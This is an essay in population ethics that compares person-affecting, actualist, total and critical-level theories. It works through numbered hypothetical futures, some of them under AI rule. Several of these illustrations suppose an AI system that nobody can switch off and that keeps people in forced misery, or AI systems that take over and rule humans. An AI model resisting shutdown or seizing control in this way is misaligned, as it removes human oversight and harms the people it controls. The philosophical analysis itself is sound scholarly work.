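# Person-affecting ethics and the ranking of human extinction above a bad AI future

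## What is being compared when an empty future is ranked against a bad one?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, and which people. It covers family planning, climate policy, and whether human extinction would be bad. Most people would say it would be, partly because an event that wiped out humanity would kill billions of people who want to go on living. But if everyone now alive lived out their full lives and had no more children, it would be much harder to name anyone for whom extinction was bad.

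A person-affecting view holds that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for some person. A victim-based theory is a person-affecting theory that judges outcomes or acts by the harms or complaints of the people who exist in them. On such a theory, an empty world can rank above a world of miserable prisoners because the empty world contains no victims. Human extinction could therefore be a lesser evil than a long future of misery under the control of AI systems. That conclusion is understandable for the very worst futures, but harder to accept for futures that are mostly good. A further problem is that the theory doesn't count the happiness in a splendid future as a reason to prefer it to an empty one.

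### Welfare levels, Ω and five futures

Philosophers in this field usually compare futures by giving each person a welfare level, a number that measures how well her whole life goes. A life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. In *Problems of Population Theory*, Jefferson McMahan (1981) proposed interpreting a life at exactly zero as neither preferable to nor worse than no life at all.

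A person who never exists in an outcome has no welfare there. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, marks this in his tables with Ω, which he distinguishes from 0, the value of a life with as much bad in it as good. Philosophers disagree about whether Ω can be treated as 0 in arithmetic. McMahan thought it can, provided that the zero isn't taken to describe the condition of an absent person, but only to mark the starting point before her life adds any good or bad. Ralf Bader, in *The asymmetry*, denies this. He thinks "better for her" compares two lives of the same person, so if she has no life in one outcome, the value of her non-existence is undefined. He can still explain what a life below zero is: roughly, a life that would have been better had it ended sooner.

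The five futures below make the arguments concrete. In each, one person already exists, with a welfare level of 10, and she represents everyone now alive. Three new people, A, B and C, may come to exist.

| Future | What happens | Existing person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | AI systems do all the work, the present generation lives out its days in comfort, and nobody has children. | 10 | Ω | Ω | Ω |
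| Captive | An AI system that nobody can switch off raises people for forced labour and keeps them in constant misery. | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Mixed | An AI-run economy gives most people good lives and works a minority into wretchedness. | 10 | 8 | 8 | −5 |
| Subordinate | AI systems rule, and they keep people fed and safe but leave them no say in anything important. | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Free | AI systems stay under human control, and people live long, healthy lives and run their own affairs. | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

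The numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows whether life under the rule of machines would come out at 2, or at 1, or below zero.

The total view, the most familiar rival to victim-based theories, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Counting the existing person's 10, the totals are 34 for Free, 21 for Mixed, 16 for Subordinate, 10 for Empty and −5 for Captive. The total view therefore also ranks Empty above Captive, so that ranking doesn't require a victim-based theory. But the total view ranks Free 24 points above Empty as well, and the person-affecting tradition began by denying that this added welfare makes Free better.

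### From Narveson to the Asymmetry

Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) responds to a common objection to utilitarianism, that if we ought to produce as much happiness as possible, we ought to have as many children as possible, so long as they would be happy on balance. He argues that the classical principle does not imply this. On his reading, "everyone should be as happy as possible" means that *if* a person exists, she should be as happy as possible, which leaves open how many people there should be.

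Narveson imagines a country named Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The newcomers raise the average without making any Fervian happier. Narveson thought that anyone who counts a happy new child as an increase in the general happiness makes the king's mistake, because nobody's happiness has increased. Even the child's has not, since the child has no earlier condition to compare with the present one.

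Narveson used logic to handle the remaining case, the miserable child. The duty to relieve suffering has the form "for every person x, if x is suffering, x gets help", or ∀x(Sx → Hx). This is equivalent to ∀x(¬Sx ∨ Hx), so one can comply either by helping a sufferer or because there is no sufferer to help. The duty is broken only if an actual person suffers and goes without help, or ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Hx). A couple who knowingly have a miserable child create such a person. A couple who decline to have a happy child create nobody, so they break no duty of this form, even a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. The same holds in Empty, because there are no new people whom anyone could fail.

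Narveson saw that the argument might imply more than he wanted. If there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would break it by having any child who was going to fall short, and he asked how many people there are for whom this could not be foreseen. He avoided this conclusion by denying that utilitarians have such a duty. At the end of the paper, he concluded that, on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people in it would not as such be morally better than one without. He thought we may prefer the one with people, but as a matter of taste.

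John Broome (2005) quotes the slogan "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", which Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, traces to a 1973 paper by Narveson. Broome calls the thought behind it the intuition of neutrality, and he shares it but argues against it. Others feel its pull less strongly. Pummer holds that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. The label "person-affecting" goes back to the same exchange. Derek Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, used it for Narveson's preferred kind of principle ("It is better to do what affects people for the better") and contrasted it with an impersonal one ("We ought to increase happiness").

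In a 1981 review of a collection of essays on future generations, McMahan named the combined position "the Asymmetry". It holds that if a person's life would be worse than no life at all, this is a strong moral reason against creating her, but if her life would be worth living, this gives no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create her. McMahan thought that common sense supported this view but that Narveson could not justify all of it. Narveson held that conceiving a child cannot affect the child for better or worse. That explains why nobody has to conceive a happy child, but it also removes the objection, for the child's sake, to conceiving a miserable one.

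McMahan suggested that Narveson needed to require a complainant, meaning that an act counts as worse for people only if it is worse for somebody who actually exists, now or later. If a person can also be harmed by being created, the whole Asymmetry follows, because a miserable child exists to complain about being created, but a happy child who was never conceived does not exist to complain about that. Elliott Thornley notes that many philosophers still find the Asymmetry attractive for this reason, but goes on to criticise the theories they build on it.

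McMahan also described a looser reading, on which an act can be worse for people simply because a different act would have been better for people, whether or not anyone exists to complain. If a good life benefits the person who gets it, then choosing Empty over Free is worse for people on the looser reading, because A, B and C would have gained 8 each, but worse for nobody on the strict one. McMahan agreed with Parfit that the looser reading leads to the same verdicts as the total view. The distinctive ranking of extinction above bad futures therefore depends on requiring an actual person with a complaint, and not just on judging acts by what is good or bad for people.

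### Better outcomes and permitted choices

Philosophers state the Asymmetry as a claim about outcomes or as a claim about choices, and the two are easily confused. In Mogensen's version, adding lives not worth living makes an outcome worse, other things equal, and adding lives worth living makes it neither better nor worse. In the version Teruji Thomas (2019) gives in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, we ought not to create additional people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may, but need not, create people who would certainly have good lives. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, also state it in terms of what is permissible. McMahan's original wording is about reasons, as is Johann Frick's (2014) in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*.

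The claim about which outcome is worse and the claim about what one may choose agree in the easy cases. Captive is worse than Empty, and one ought not to choose it. Free is neither better nor worse than Empty, and one may choose either. Neither claim, as stated, covers Mixed, where some new lives are good and one is bad. Bader's theory shows that one claim can hold without the other. On his view, outcomes with different numbers of people cannot be ranked, so Captive is not worse than Empty, but it is still wrong to bring the captives into existence. Imagine a life that goes badly from its first moment, and an agent who would cut it short whenever that made it better. At any moment in the life, she would already have stopped it earlier. So the life never gets going, and creating it conflicts with a commitment that a morally responsive agent would have. Whether or not this argument succeeds,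 it reaches a prohibition without ranking the outcomes.

Thomas has a different reason for separating what one ought to choose from which outcome is better. The harm-minimisation view says that one ought to choose the option with the least total harm to the people who exist in it. Suppose that in option A, Adam exists alone with a welfare of 100. In B, Adam, Eve and Cain all exist at 105. In C, Adam has 95 and the other two have 125 each. When only two options are available, one ought to choose B over A, because Adam gains and the newcomers have good lives; C over B, because the same people exist and Eve and Cain gain much more than Adam loses; and A over C, because Adam does better and nobody has to create Eve and Cain. These choices form a cycle. Thomas accepts that "better than" cannot be cyclic, since if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first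 must be better than the third. He therefore works with what one ought to choose and does not claim to rank outcomes.

The distinction has large consequences when the populations are large. Thomas imagines a Good Future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives and an Extinct Future with none. On the total view, turning a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future into a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future would be worth ten times the wellbeing of all eight billion people now alive. On the Asymmetry, it is permissible to choose the Extinct Future outright. Thomas is speaking here of something like impartial concern for people's welfare, and he leaves room for other considerations that might require us to choose the Good Future. Calling extinction permissible also does not imply that it would be the better outcome, or that there is any reason to prefer it to a good future.

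### What the example holds fixed

In all five futures the existing person stays at 10. Thomas's statement of the Asymmetry has the same condition, since it covers only choices "with no effect on those who independently exist". This condition isolates the question of what new lives contribute, and Narveson similarly separated a birth's effects on the child from its effects on everybody else. But holding the existing person's level fixed is a strong assumption. If an AI system killed her early and her level in Empty fell from 10 to 4, Empty would have a victim too, and most of the ways AI might end humanity involve deaths like hers. Even a peaceful end could leave the last generation worse off. Narveson thought there might be a duty to have children in only one case, where a population would otherwise suffer from being too small. The existing person in Empty avoids that problem only because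 machines do the work that younger people would have done.

Human extinction also differs from an empty future, in which no further people or, on a wider reading, no further sentient beings come to exist. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which could kill all humans but spare most other animals, because pathogens seldom jump to distant relatives of their hosts. The Earth would still be full of creatures that can suffer. Toby Ord, whose estimates Mogensen cites, attributes about a fifth of this century's existential risk to such pandemics. *Homo sapiens* would also be extinct in a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still much like ours, yet many of us would hesitate to call that future empty. If the AI systems that replaced us after a takeover had experiences of their own, the future would not be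 empty on the wider reading, and how it compared with Captive would depend on how their lives went.

The field's usual terms help little with this comparison. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Mogensen quotes, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. It therefore includes both Empty and Captive, but does not rank them.

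A last simplification is that A, B and C are the same three people in every future that contains them. In reality they would almost certainly be different people, which creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Who a person is depends on when her parents conceived her, since a different sperm or egg would have produced somebody else. Any large change in policy shifts the timing of conceptions across a whole society, and after a few generations, McMahan observed, there will probably be nobody alive who would have existed without the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many philosophers took this to refute the person-affecting idea, because it seems to excuse us from almost any damage we do to the far future. McMahan reports that two contributors to the essays he reviewed disagreed about this consequence. Thomas Schwartz accepted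 it, while Richard Sikora thought any theory that had it could be dismissed out of hand. In the example, if the same A exists in Subordinate and in Free, then in Subordinate she has 2 instead of 8 and a complaint worth 6. If Free would have contained other people instead, her only alternative was Ω, and on the strict reading a life at 2 gives her no complaint. The captive at −5, if a person can be harmed by being created at all, can complain that her life is below zero, whether or not she could have had a better one.

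## Why would a theory about victims prefer a future with nobody in it?

A captive at −5 can complain about having been created only if existing can be worse for a person than never existing. Philosophers who judge outcomes by their effects on people disagree about whether it can, and whether their theories rank Empty above Captive at all depends on the answer. If a theorist grants the captives their complaint, Empty does very well, because it contains no new people who could complain about being created or about missing out on happiness.

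Each comparison below is between Empty and one other future, as if they were the only options. Some verdicts change when a third option is available, mostly those about lives that are worth living but could have gone better.

### Nobody worse off

The strictest person-affecting view holds that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. On this view, Captive is worse than Empty only if someone is worse off in Captive. The existing person has 10 either way. A, B and C have −5 in Captive but never exist in Empty, so they are not worse off in Captive. Captive is therefore not worse than Empty, and this would be true even if A, B and C were at −500.

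The strict view still ranks futures that contain the same people. Captive is worse than Subordinate because A, B and C are each 7 points worse off in it. The view can therefore guide a government deciding how an AI system should treat the people it will raise, but not one deciding whether such people should exist.

Bader thinks the Asymmetry can't be derived from the value of lives alone. If we can compare existing with never existing, we have a reason not to create the captives, but we also have a reason to create the happy people in Free. If we can't, we have neither reason, a result he attributes to the philosopher David Heyd. Bader also denies that Captive could be worse in some general sense without being worse for anybody in particular. In his theory, to say that one distribution of welfare is better than another is to say something about how the people in them fare, so if the comparison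 fails for each captive, it fails for the world as a whole. He doubts that rights would help, either. Before the captive exists, there is nobody to hold a right against being created, and once she exists it is too late to respect it.

This is why he turned to the agent who would cut a bad life short at every moment and so could never let it begin. He thinks this repair is easier than the one a total utilitarian would need, because it is easier to add a missing reason than to explain away one that follows from your values. The argument fits Captive, where the misery is constant. It needs adjusting for a woman who has thirty good years before an AI takeover and then suffers so much that her life has negative value overall. Stopping her life at ten would be worse for her than stopping it at thirty, so the agent has no reason to keep moving the stopping point earlier.

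Bader offers two ways of extending the argument. On the coarse version, the agent can only choose, at each moment, between ending the life and letting it run its full course. Ending it is always better, so again the life never begins. On the fine version, the agent stops the life at its peak, so creating it is unobjectionable. The difference matters because many imagined AI catastrophes follow a period of prosperity. On the fine version, people today could knowingly create a generation that would flourish for decades and then fall into captivity, and the objection would apply to their captivity but not to creating them.

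### Two kinds of harm

A more common explanation of the Asymmetry is that a miserable life harms the person who has it. Campbell's *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. A person suffers comparative harm under an option if she would exist and be better off under an alternative. She suffers existential harm if her welfare is below zero and she would never exist under some alternative. In Campbell's example, Anne could exist with welfare of −10, exist with welfare of 10, or never exist. At −10 she suffers a comparative harm of 20, because she could have had 10, and an existential harm of 10, because she could have never existed.

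Campbell speaks of options that "result in" harm and avoids claiming that the agent harms anyone. Someone who lets a child drown may only allow the harm, but the child still suffers it. Campbell's wording suits Captive because the people who could have prevented the takeover may never have mistreated anybody.

The argument for the strict view starts by supposing that Captive comes about and that Empty would have been better for A. Then it seems that, if Empty had come about, it would have been better for A than Captive. But A would not have existed in Empty, and nothing can be better or worse for someone who never exists. So Empty can't be better for her. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, denies that what is better for A as things stand must still be better for her in a world where she never exists. He compares interests to preferences. A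 miserable person can prefer a world in which she never existed, although she would have had no preferences there. In the same way, A's actual interests can favour Empty, although she would have had no interests there.

This is a good reply, but it works equally well for happy lives. If Free comes about, A's actual interests favour Free over Empty, and Spencer accepts that Free is better for her. Existential harm therefore explains what is wrong with Captive, but not why we should be indifferent to the happiness in Free. To explain that, a defender of the Asymmetry has to add McMahan's requirement of an actual complainant, which can't be met in Empty because the people who would have been happy never exist.

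### Adding up the harm

The harm-minimisation view includes that addition in its calculation. Thomas calls it the best-known approach to the Asymmetry and discusses versions by Michael McDermott and Christopher Meacham. If a person s exists in option x, her harm there is the largest amount by which she could have been better off under any available option y: h(s, x) = max over y of [w(s, y) − w(s, x)], where w(s, x) is her welfare in x and Ω counts as zero. We ought to choose the option with the smallest total harm to the people who exist in it.

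In Thomas's first case, Adam has a welfare of 0 whatever happens. He can be alone, or Eve can exist alongside him with a welfare of −1 or 1. If the choice is between leaving Adam alone and creating Eve at −1, creating her involves 1 unit of harm, because non-existence counts as 0 for her. Leaving Adam alone involves no harm, so that is what one ought to do. If Eve would have 1 instead, either act is permissible because neither involves any harm. She loses nothing by existing, and if she doesn't exist, the sum of harms includes only Adam.

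The same reasoning applies to the five futures. When the alternative is Empty, Captive contains 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 units of harm, Mixed contains 5 units, all suffered by C, and Subordinate and Free contain none. Empty contains no harm in any of these comparisons, so one ought to choose it over Captive and over Mixed, but one may choose either future when comparing Empty with Subordinate or Free. Thomas himself rejects the verdict that one ought to choose Empty over Mixed, calling it radically pro-extinction.

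The harm-minimisation view treats Ω as zero, and it differs from the total view only because it leaves absent people out of the sum. If we summed harm over everyone who might exist, A, B and C would each suffer 8 units in Empty by missing out on Free, and we would have to choose Free. In any choice between two options, the difference in total harm would then equal the difference in total welfare, so the rule would agree with the total view.

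If the existing person couldn't have done better under another option, Empty contains no harm. No option can contain less, so Empty is permissible. It becomes obligatory if even one person in the alternative future has welfare below zero, no matter how many happy people live alongside her.

Only the interests of people already alive can count against Empty. Thomas compares a world in which Adam lives alone at 10 with a world in which Adam, Eve and Cain all live at 9. The only harm is Adam's loss of 1 point, so we ought to choose the world in which he lives alone. As Thomas notes, it would then be wrong to continue human life if doing so made the present generation even slightly worse off. An equally small loss can also rule out Empty. Suppose the last generation in Empty found a childless world dispiriting and ended up at 9, when they could have had 10 in Free. Empty would now contain 1 unit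 of harm and Free none, so we would have to choose Free because of 1 point for someone already alive, even though the 24 points at stake for A, B and C had no influence on the choice.

Thomas calls the verdict that Adam must stay alone "hard". On a "soft" version, we may create good lives even if this makes existing people somewhat worse off, so long as total welfare doesn't fall. The hard verdict looks right if the choice is between feeding a starving child and creating an additional happy one. But Thomas is inclined to think that good new lives can make up for bad new ones, and he finds it puzzling that they could do that without also making up for a small loss to Adam. He leaves the question open.

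Two later theories in the same family differ on whether Mixed is allowed. On Joe Horton's theory, as Campbell restates it, an option is wrong if someone in it can reasonably object. Leaving consent aside, she needs an alternative that is better for her, gives more total welfare to the people who exist in the option she objects to, contains more total welfare overall, and is itself open to no reasonable objection. The captives can object to Captive because Empty is such an alternative. It gives the four people in Captive a total of 10, counting zero for the three who wouldn't exist, while Captive gives them −5. C can't object to Mixed, because Mixed gives its four people 21 and Empty would give them only 10. So Horton's theory forbids Captive and allows Mixed. McDermott's 2019 revision of his view requires only that the alternative be better for the objector and contain less total harm. C's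 objection to Mixed meets that test, so the revised view forbids Mixed as well.

### Where a loss counts

The decision to leave absent people out of the sum needs a defence. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, offers one while conceding that never existing is a real loss to a person who would have been happy. On her account, A, B and C each lose 8 points in Empty when they could have had Free. But according to her loss distinction thesis, a loss counts against a future only if the person who bears it exists in that future at some time. She calls the losses people bear in futures where they exist ordinary losses. Existential losses are those they bear in futures where they never exist, and these have no moral weight. (The terms are confusingly close. Existential harm befalls people who exist, and existential loss befalls people who don't.)

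Captive is worse than Empty because each new person in Captive bears an ordinary loss of 5. Roberts holds that Free and Empty are equally good, provided that no available future is even better for the new people. She also considers a case similar to Mixed, in which we can populate a distant planet with many people at 10 and a smaller number at −10. She ranks the populated planet below the empty one but argues that populating it can be permissible.

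The thesis rests on what she calls the existence condition. A future x is worse than a future y only if somebody who exists in x is worse off there than in some available future, whether y or another. The only person who exists in Empty is at 10 there and in each of the other four futures. So Empty can't be worse than any of them, including Free.

Roberts is replying to McMahan, who named the Asymmetry and now argues against half of it. McMahan starts from Jonathan Glover's imagined pill, which makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's numbers, the present generation rises from 8 to 10, and a great many future people who would have had 10 never exist. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who will never live. He reasons that if a miserable child's interests count before she is created, a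 happy child's should too. Roberts agrees that both children matter for their own sakes, but denies that all their losses therefore matter. McMahan would need to show that a loss counts even in a world where the person who would bear it never exists, and he can't assume this because it is the point in dispute.

That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish her thesis. She supports the thesis mainly with examples of trading one child against others. Suppose somebody lets a two-year-old's welfare fall from 10 to 0. Roberts thinks that creating twenty happy children, or any larger number, wouldn't make up for it. Many readers will agree, but the example doesn't prove her thesis. A person could refuse to trade a living child's loss for any number of new lives and still hold that missing lives count when no living person loses anything, which is exactly how Free differs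 from Empty. To resist that compromise, Roberts has to rely on the intuition that a couple who decline to have another happy child have not made the world worse.

### Counting only actual people

Actualists ignore the people missing from Empty for the simpler reason that they aren't actual. On strong actualism, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as the outcome of any alternative. Who counts as actual depends on what we do. If humanity chooses Captive, then A, B and C are actual, Empty would have been better for them, and humanity has acted wrongly. If it chooses Empty, only the existing person is actual. Captive would have been just as good for her, so choosing Captive would have been permissible.

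Spencer calls an option like this elusively permissible, meaning it is permissible only as long as nobody chooses it. Campbell and Kaczmarek object that creating miserable people should be wrong whether or not anyone does it. The defect matters little in practice when the choice is between Captive and Empty, since anyone who wants to avoid wrongdoing can choose Empty. But suppose that ending humanity peacefully is no longer possible, and the choice is between Captive and a crueller future in which different people live at −9. Strong actualism then implies that whichever future we choose is wrong and the other would have been right, so if we choose Captive, we ought to have chosen the crueller future. Spencer regards such verdicts as clearly false.

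Free produces the opposite pattern, which Spencer defends. If Free comes about, it was obligatory, because it is better for A, B and C than Empty. If Empty comes about, either choice was permissible. On his reading, the Asymmetry requires only that nobody violates a duty to create happy people, and nobody can violate a duty that exists only when we have fulfilled it. He supports this by considering how people would look back on such choices. The people in Free could be glad that their ancestors didn't choose Empty, while someone looking back from Empty would have no comparable reason for regret.

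Two revisions remove the elusive permissions. Under Caspar Hare's weak actualism, we judge each option by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose it, so Captive is wrong whatever we do. Under Spencer's stable actualism, we prefer options that are best both for actual people and for the people who would exist if we chose them. Captive fails this test too, and Spencer keeps his verdict on Free. If we add up welfare, both revisions permit Mixed, because its new people have 11 points in total and would have none in Empty.

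Other objections remain. Gustafsson (2024) describes a case in which a utilitarianism that counts only the actual population prescribes choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter. Campbell and Kaczmarek show that all of these actualist theories, including the revised ones, can require a person to have a happy child, even though this is worse for her, when she also has a third, impermissible option.

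### Rankings without victims

The total view, which simply adds up welfare, avoids all these difficulties. On this view, Captive is 15 points behind Empty, the same margin as on the harm-minimisation view. But Subordinate is 6 points ahead of Empty, and Mixed is 11 ahead because the 16 points that A and B gain outweigh C's loss of 5.

Critical-level utilitarians also add up welfare, but they first subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life. Mogensen explains that adding a life exactly at this level makes the outcome neither better nor worse. When the level is zero, the theory is the same as the total view. One reason to set it higher is to avoid the repugnant conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that some vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than a population of very good ones. Another is to give weight to longevity. With the level at 3, one long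 life at 10 contributes 7, while two lives half as long, at 5 each, contribute 4 in total.

At that level, the three captives contribute −8 each, and Captive falls 24 points behind Empty. Mixed stays ahead by 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. Subordinate falls 3 points behind, because each of its new people contributes −1. They have lives worth living and no complaint about having been created, yet the future without them ranks higher. The ranking depends on where we set the level. Subordinate drops below Empty once the level passes 2, Mixed once it passes about 3.7, and Free once it passes 8.

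Mogensen illustrates how strange the implications can be with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines an economy that runs largely on emulations of human brains. "Spurs", copies that last for minutes or hours, do most of the work. Even if a spur's life were pleasant throughout, it would probably be too short to reach any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A world of spurs that is very good on the total view could therefore count as a catastrophe on a critical-level view.

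The average view, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, is even less favorable to the populated futures in our examples. Average welfare is 10 in Empty and 8.5 in Free, so Empty ranks above every other outcome. This depends on the existing person being better off than any of the newcomers. A serious version of the view would also include everyone who has already lived and died in the average, which could reverse the result.

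Almost every theory here ranks Empty above Captive or forbids choosing Captive when Empty is available. The strict view is an exception unless we add Bader's constraint, and strong actualism is an exception if we choose Empty. The verdicts on the other three futures differ between theories. Even Free is better than Empty only on some theories. On others it is merely permissible or equally good, and on the average view it is worse. The table gives the verdicts on each future when Empty is the only alternative.

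| Theory | Captive | Mixed | Subordinate | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict view | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| Harm-minimisation view | Empty obligatory | Empty obligatory | Either permissible | Either permissible |
| Horton's theory | Empty obligatory | Either permissible | Either permissible | Either permissible |
| Loss distinction thesis | Empty better | Empty better | Equally good | Equally good |
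| Strong actualism | Wrong if we choose it, otherwise permissible | Obligatory if we choose it, otherwise optional | Obligatory if we choose it, otherwise optional | Obligatory if we choose it, otherwise optional |
| Weak actualism | Empty obligatory | Either permissible | Either permissible | Either permissible |
| Total view | Empty better by 15 | Mixed better by 11 | Subordinate better by 6 | Free better by 24 |
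| Critical level of 3 | Empty better by 24 | Mixed better by 2 | Empty better by 3 | Free better by 15 |

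## Do a few miserable lives count against billions of good ones?

On the harm-minimisation view, C's life at −5 makes Empty obligatory over Mixed, however many happy people live beside her. Any long human future will contain at least one life as bad as hers. Critics of the Asymmetry have concluded that its defenders must prefer extinction to practically any future, even one we would be glad to leave to our descendants.

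### The extinction objection

Richard Sikora made this argument in 1978, in the collection of essays that McMahan reviewed. Nils Holtug gave a shorter version in 2004, which Mogensen (2021) quotes in *Do not go gentle* before arguing against it. Holtug imagines that the last few people on Earth can either carry on the human race or have no children, and that they would be equally happy either way. A few of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable. That misery would count against carrying on the human race, but "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing", so it would be better to let humanity die out.

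Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) develops the objection with a case called Mostly Good or Extinction. In one future, nearly everybody has an excellent life, but a very small percentage have a painful disease that makes their lives not worth living. In the other future, nobody exists. Beckstead thinks the first future is clearly better. He argues that defenders of the Asymmetry have to deny this, because they give weight to the bad lives and none to the good ones. He takes the case from Parfit, who called a similar result the Absurd Conclusion.

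Beckstead also applies the objection to risks. In one case, space explorers find a planet where very happy creatures will probably evolve, though a few of them might have lives not worth living. The planet has no resources the explorers want, so they destroy it to be safe. In another case, a mother can either have a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or make sure that the child's life is exactly neutral. If flourishing counts for nothing, she should choose the neutral life. Beckstead thinks that an action that could turn out badly but couldn't turn out well is bad in expectation, and on the Asymmetry, having a child seems to be such an action.

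Mogensen's reply begins with an unstated premise in Holtug's argument. Going from Empty to Mixed adds C at −5, which makes things worse, and A and B at 8, which is neutral. To conclude that Mixed is worse overall, we need to assume that a bad change plus a neutral change is always a bad change. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, called this the decomposition principle. It would hold if a neutral change added zero, since −5 plus 0 is −5, but Mogensen argues that defenders of the Asymmetry can't understand neutrality in that way.

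### Why neutral cannot mean equal

If an added good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, it is natural to conclude that the outcomes with and without it are equally good. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, showed why this reading fails, and Mogensen illustrates the problem with three outcomes. Each list gives the welfare levels of the same two possible people, in the same order:

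- (5, Ω)
- (5, 5)
- (5, 6)

If adding a good life leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are both exactly as good as the first outcome, and so exactly as good as each other. But they contain the same two people, and (5, 6) is better for the second person and no worse for the first. The same reasoning would make Subordinate exactly as good as Free, since both add only good lives to Empty, even though A, B and C each have 6 more points in Free.

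Broome concludes that if adding a neutral life leaves the world exactly as good as before, at most one welfare level can be neutral. This view is critical-level utilitarianism, or something close to it, and it abandons the original idea that a wide range of decent lives is neutral.

Defenders of the Asymmetry therefore need a different relation, incommensurateness. Two outcomes are incommensurate if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. The values at stake were so different that there may have been no precise way to weigh them. If (5, Ω) and (5, 5) are incommensurate, we can improve the second to (5, 6) without making it better than the first. If they were equal, any improvement to the second would make it better. Two outcomes can also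 each be incommensurate with a third without being incommensurate with each other, so we don't have to say that (5, 5) and (5, 6) are incommensurate. Steele writes in *Neutrality and longtermism* that all sides of the debate agree with Broome that neutrality has to mean incommensurateness.

### How good lives cancel bad ones

Broome discovered a surprising consequence of incommensurateness, which Mogensen presents with the outcomes (5, Ω), (5, 1) and (4, 4). The third outcome is better than the second, because the same two people exist, the total is higher, and they share it equally. The second outcome isn't worse than the first, because it only adds a good life. So the third isn't worse than the first, because if the first were better than the third, it would also be better than the second.

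Yet the third outcome differs from the first only in that the existing person loses a point, which is bad, and a new person has a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one. Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy, because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Mogensen credits Tomi Francis with a modified case that applies directly to the extinction objection. It uses three possible people and the outcomes (5, Ω, Ω), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5).

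1. The first outcome isn't better than the second, because both of the people added in the second have lives worth living.
2. The third outcome is better than the second. The second person loses 2 points, but the third person gains 4.
3. If the first outcome were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, which contradicts step 1. So the first outcome isn't better than the third.

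The third outcome adds one bad life and one good life to the first, and it still isn't worse. It isn't better either, because raising the −1 to 1 would improve it, and by neutrality even the improved outcome wouldn't be better than the first. The first and third outcomes are therefore incommensurate, as Southan describes them in a *Summary* of Mogensen's paper.

The argument works for Mixed if we add a sixth future, Modest, in which all three new people have lives that are just worth living.

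| Future | Existing person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10 | Ω | Ω | Ω |
| Modest | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10 | 8 | 8 | −5 |

Empty isn't better than Modest, because Modest adds only good lives. In Mixed, A and B each have 7 more points than in Modest, and C has 6 fewer. If the gain of 14 outweighs the loss of 6, Mixed is better than Modest, so Empty can't be better than Mixed. Modest can be ranked against the other outcomes even if nobody could bring it about, because the argument concerns how good possible outcomes are.

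The same idea helps with Beckstead's argument about risk. He compares having a child to pressing a button that might cause a disability and would at best leave things as they are. But a happy child's existence changes things, leading to an outcome that is incommensurate with the childless one. Suppose a child could have a life at 1 for certain, or a 99.99% chance of 8 and a 0.01% chance of −5. By the Asymmetry, having no child isn't better than having the child at 1. The gamble gives her a much better prospect, so having no child isn't better than the gamble either. Beckstead anticipates an appeal to the child's prospects and changes his example so that a different child would be born in each case and no single child has the good prospect. To save the argument, a defender would have to add that it makes no difference which child gets which life.

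### How far the reply reaches

Mogensen's argument shows that the Asymmetry doesn't by itself imply that a mostly good future is worse than extinction. It doesn't show that everyone who accepts the Asymmetry can avoid that conclusion, because its second step depends on trade-offs between people. In Broome's case, the better outcome had both a higher total and more equality, but in the step from Modest to Mixed, C goes from a life worth living to a miserable one so that A and B can have more. Anyone who thinks no gains to happy people could make up for this will deny that Mixed is better than Modest, which the argument requires. Mogensen claims only that such trade-offs are plausible and consistent with the Asymmetry.

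The argument doesn't require happiness and misery to be equally important, though. Suppose each point below zero counts three times as much as a point above. Mixed then scores 16 − 15 = 1, less than Modest's 3. But we can replace Modest with a future in which A, B and C each have 0.1. That future scores 0.3, so Mixed is better and the argument works again. It fails only if misery counts at least 3.2 times as much as happiness.

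The same people must also exist in Modest and Mixed. This is easy to imagine for C, who is miserable because of how an AI-run economy treats her. It is harder for the people in Beckstead's example if their disease is genetic and no version of their lives could have been worth living. The defender would again need to say that it doesn't matter who occupies which position.

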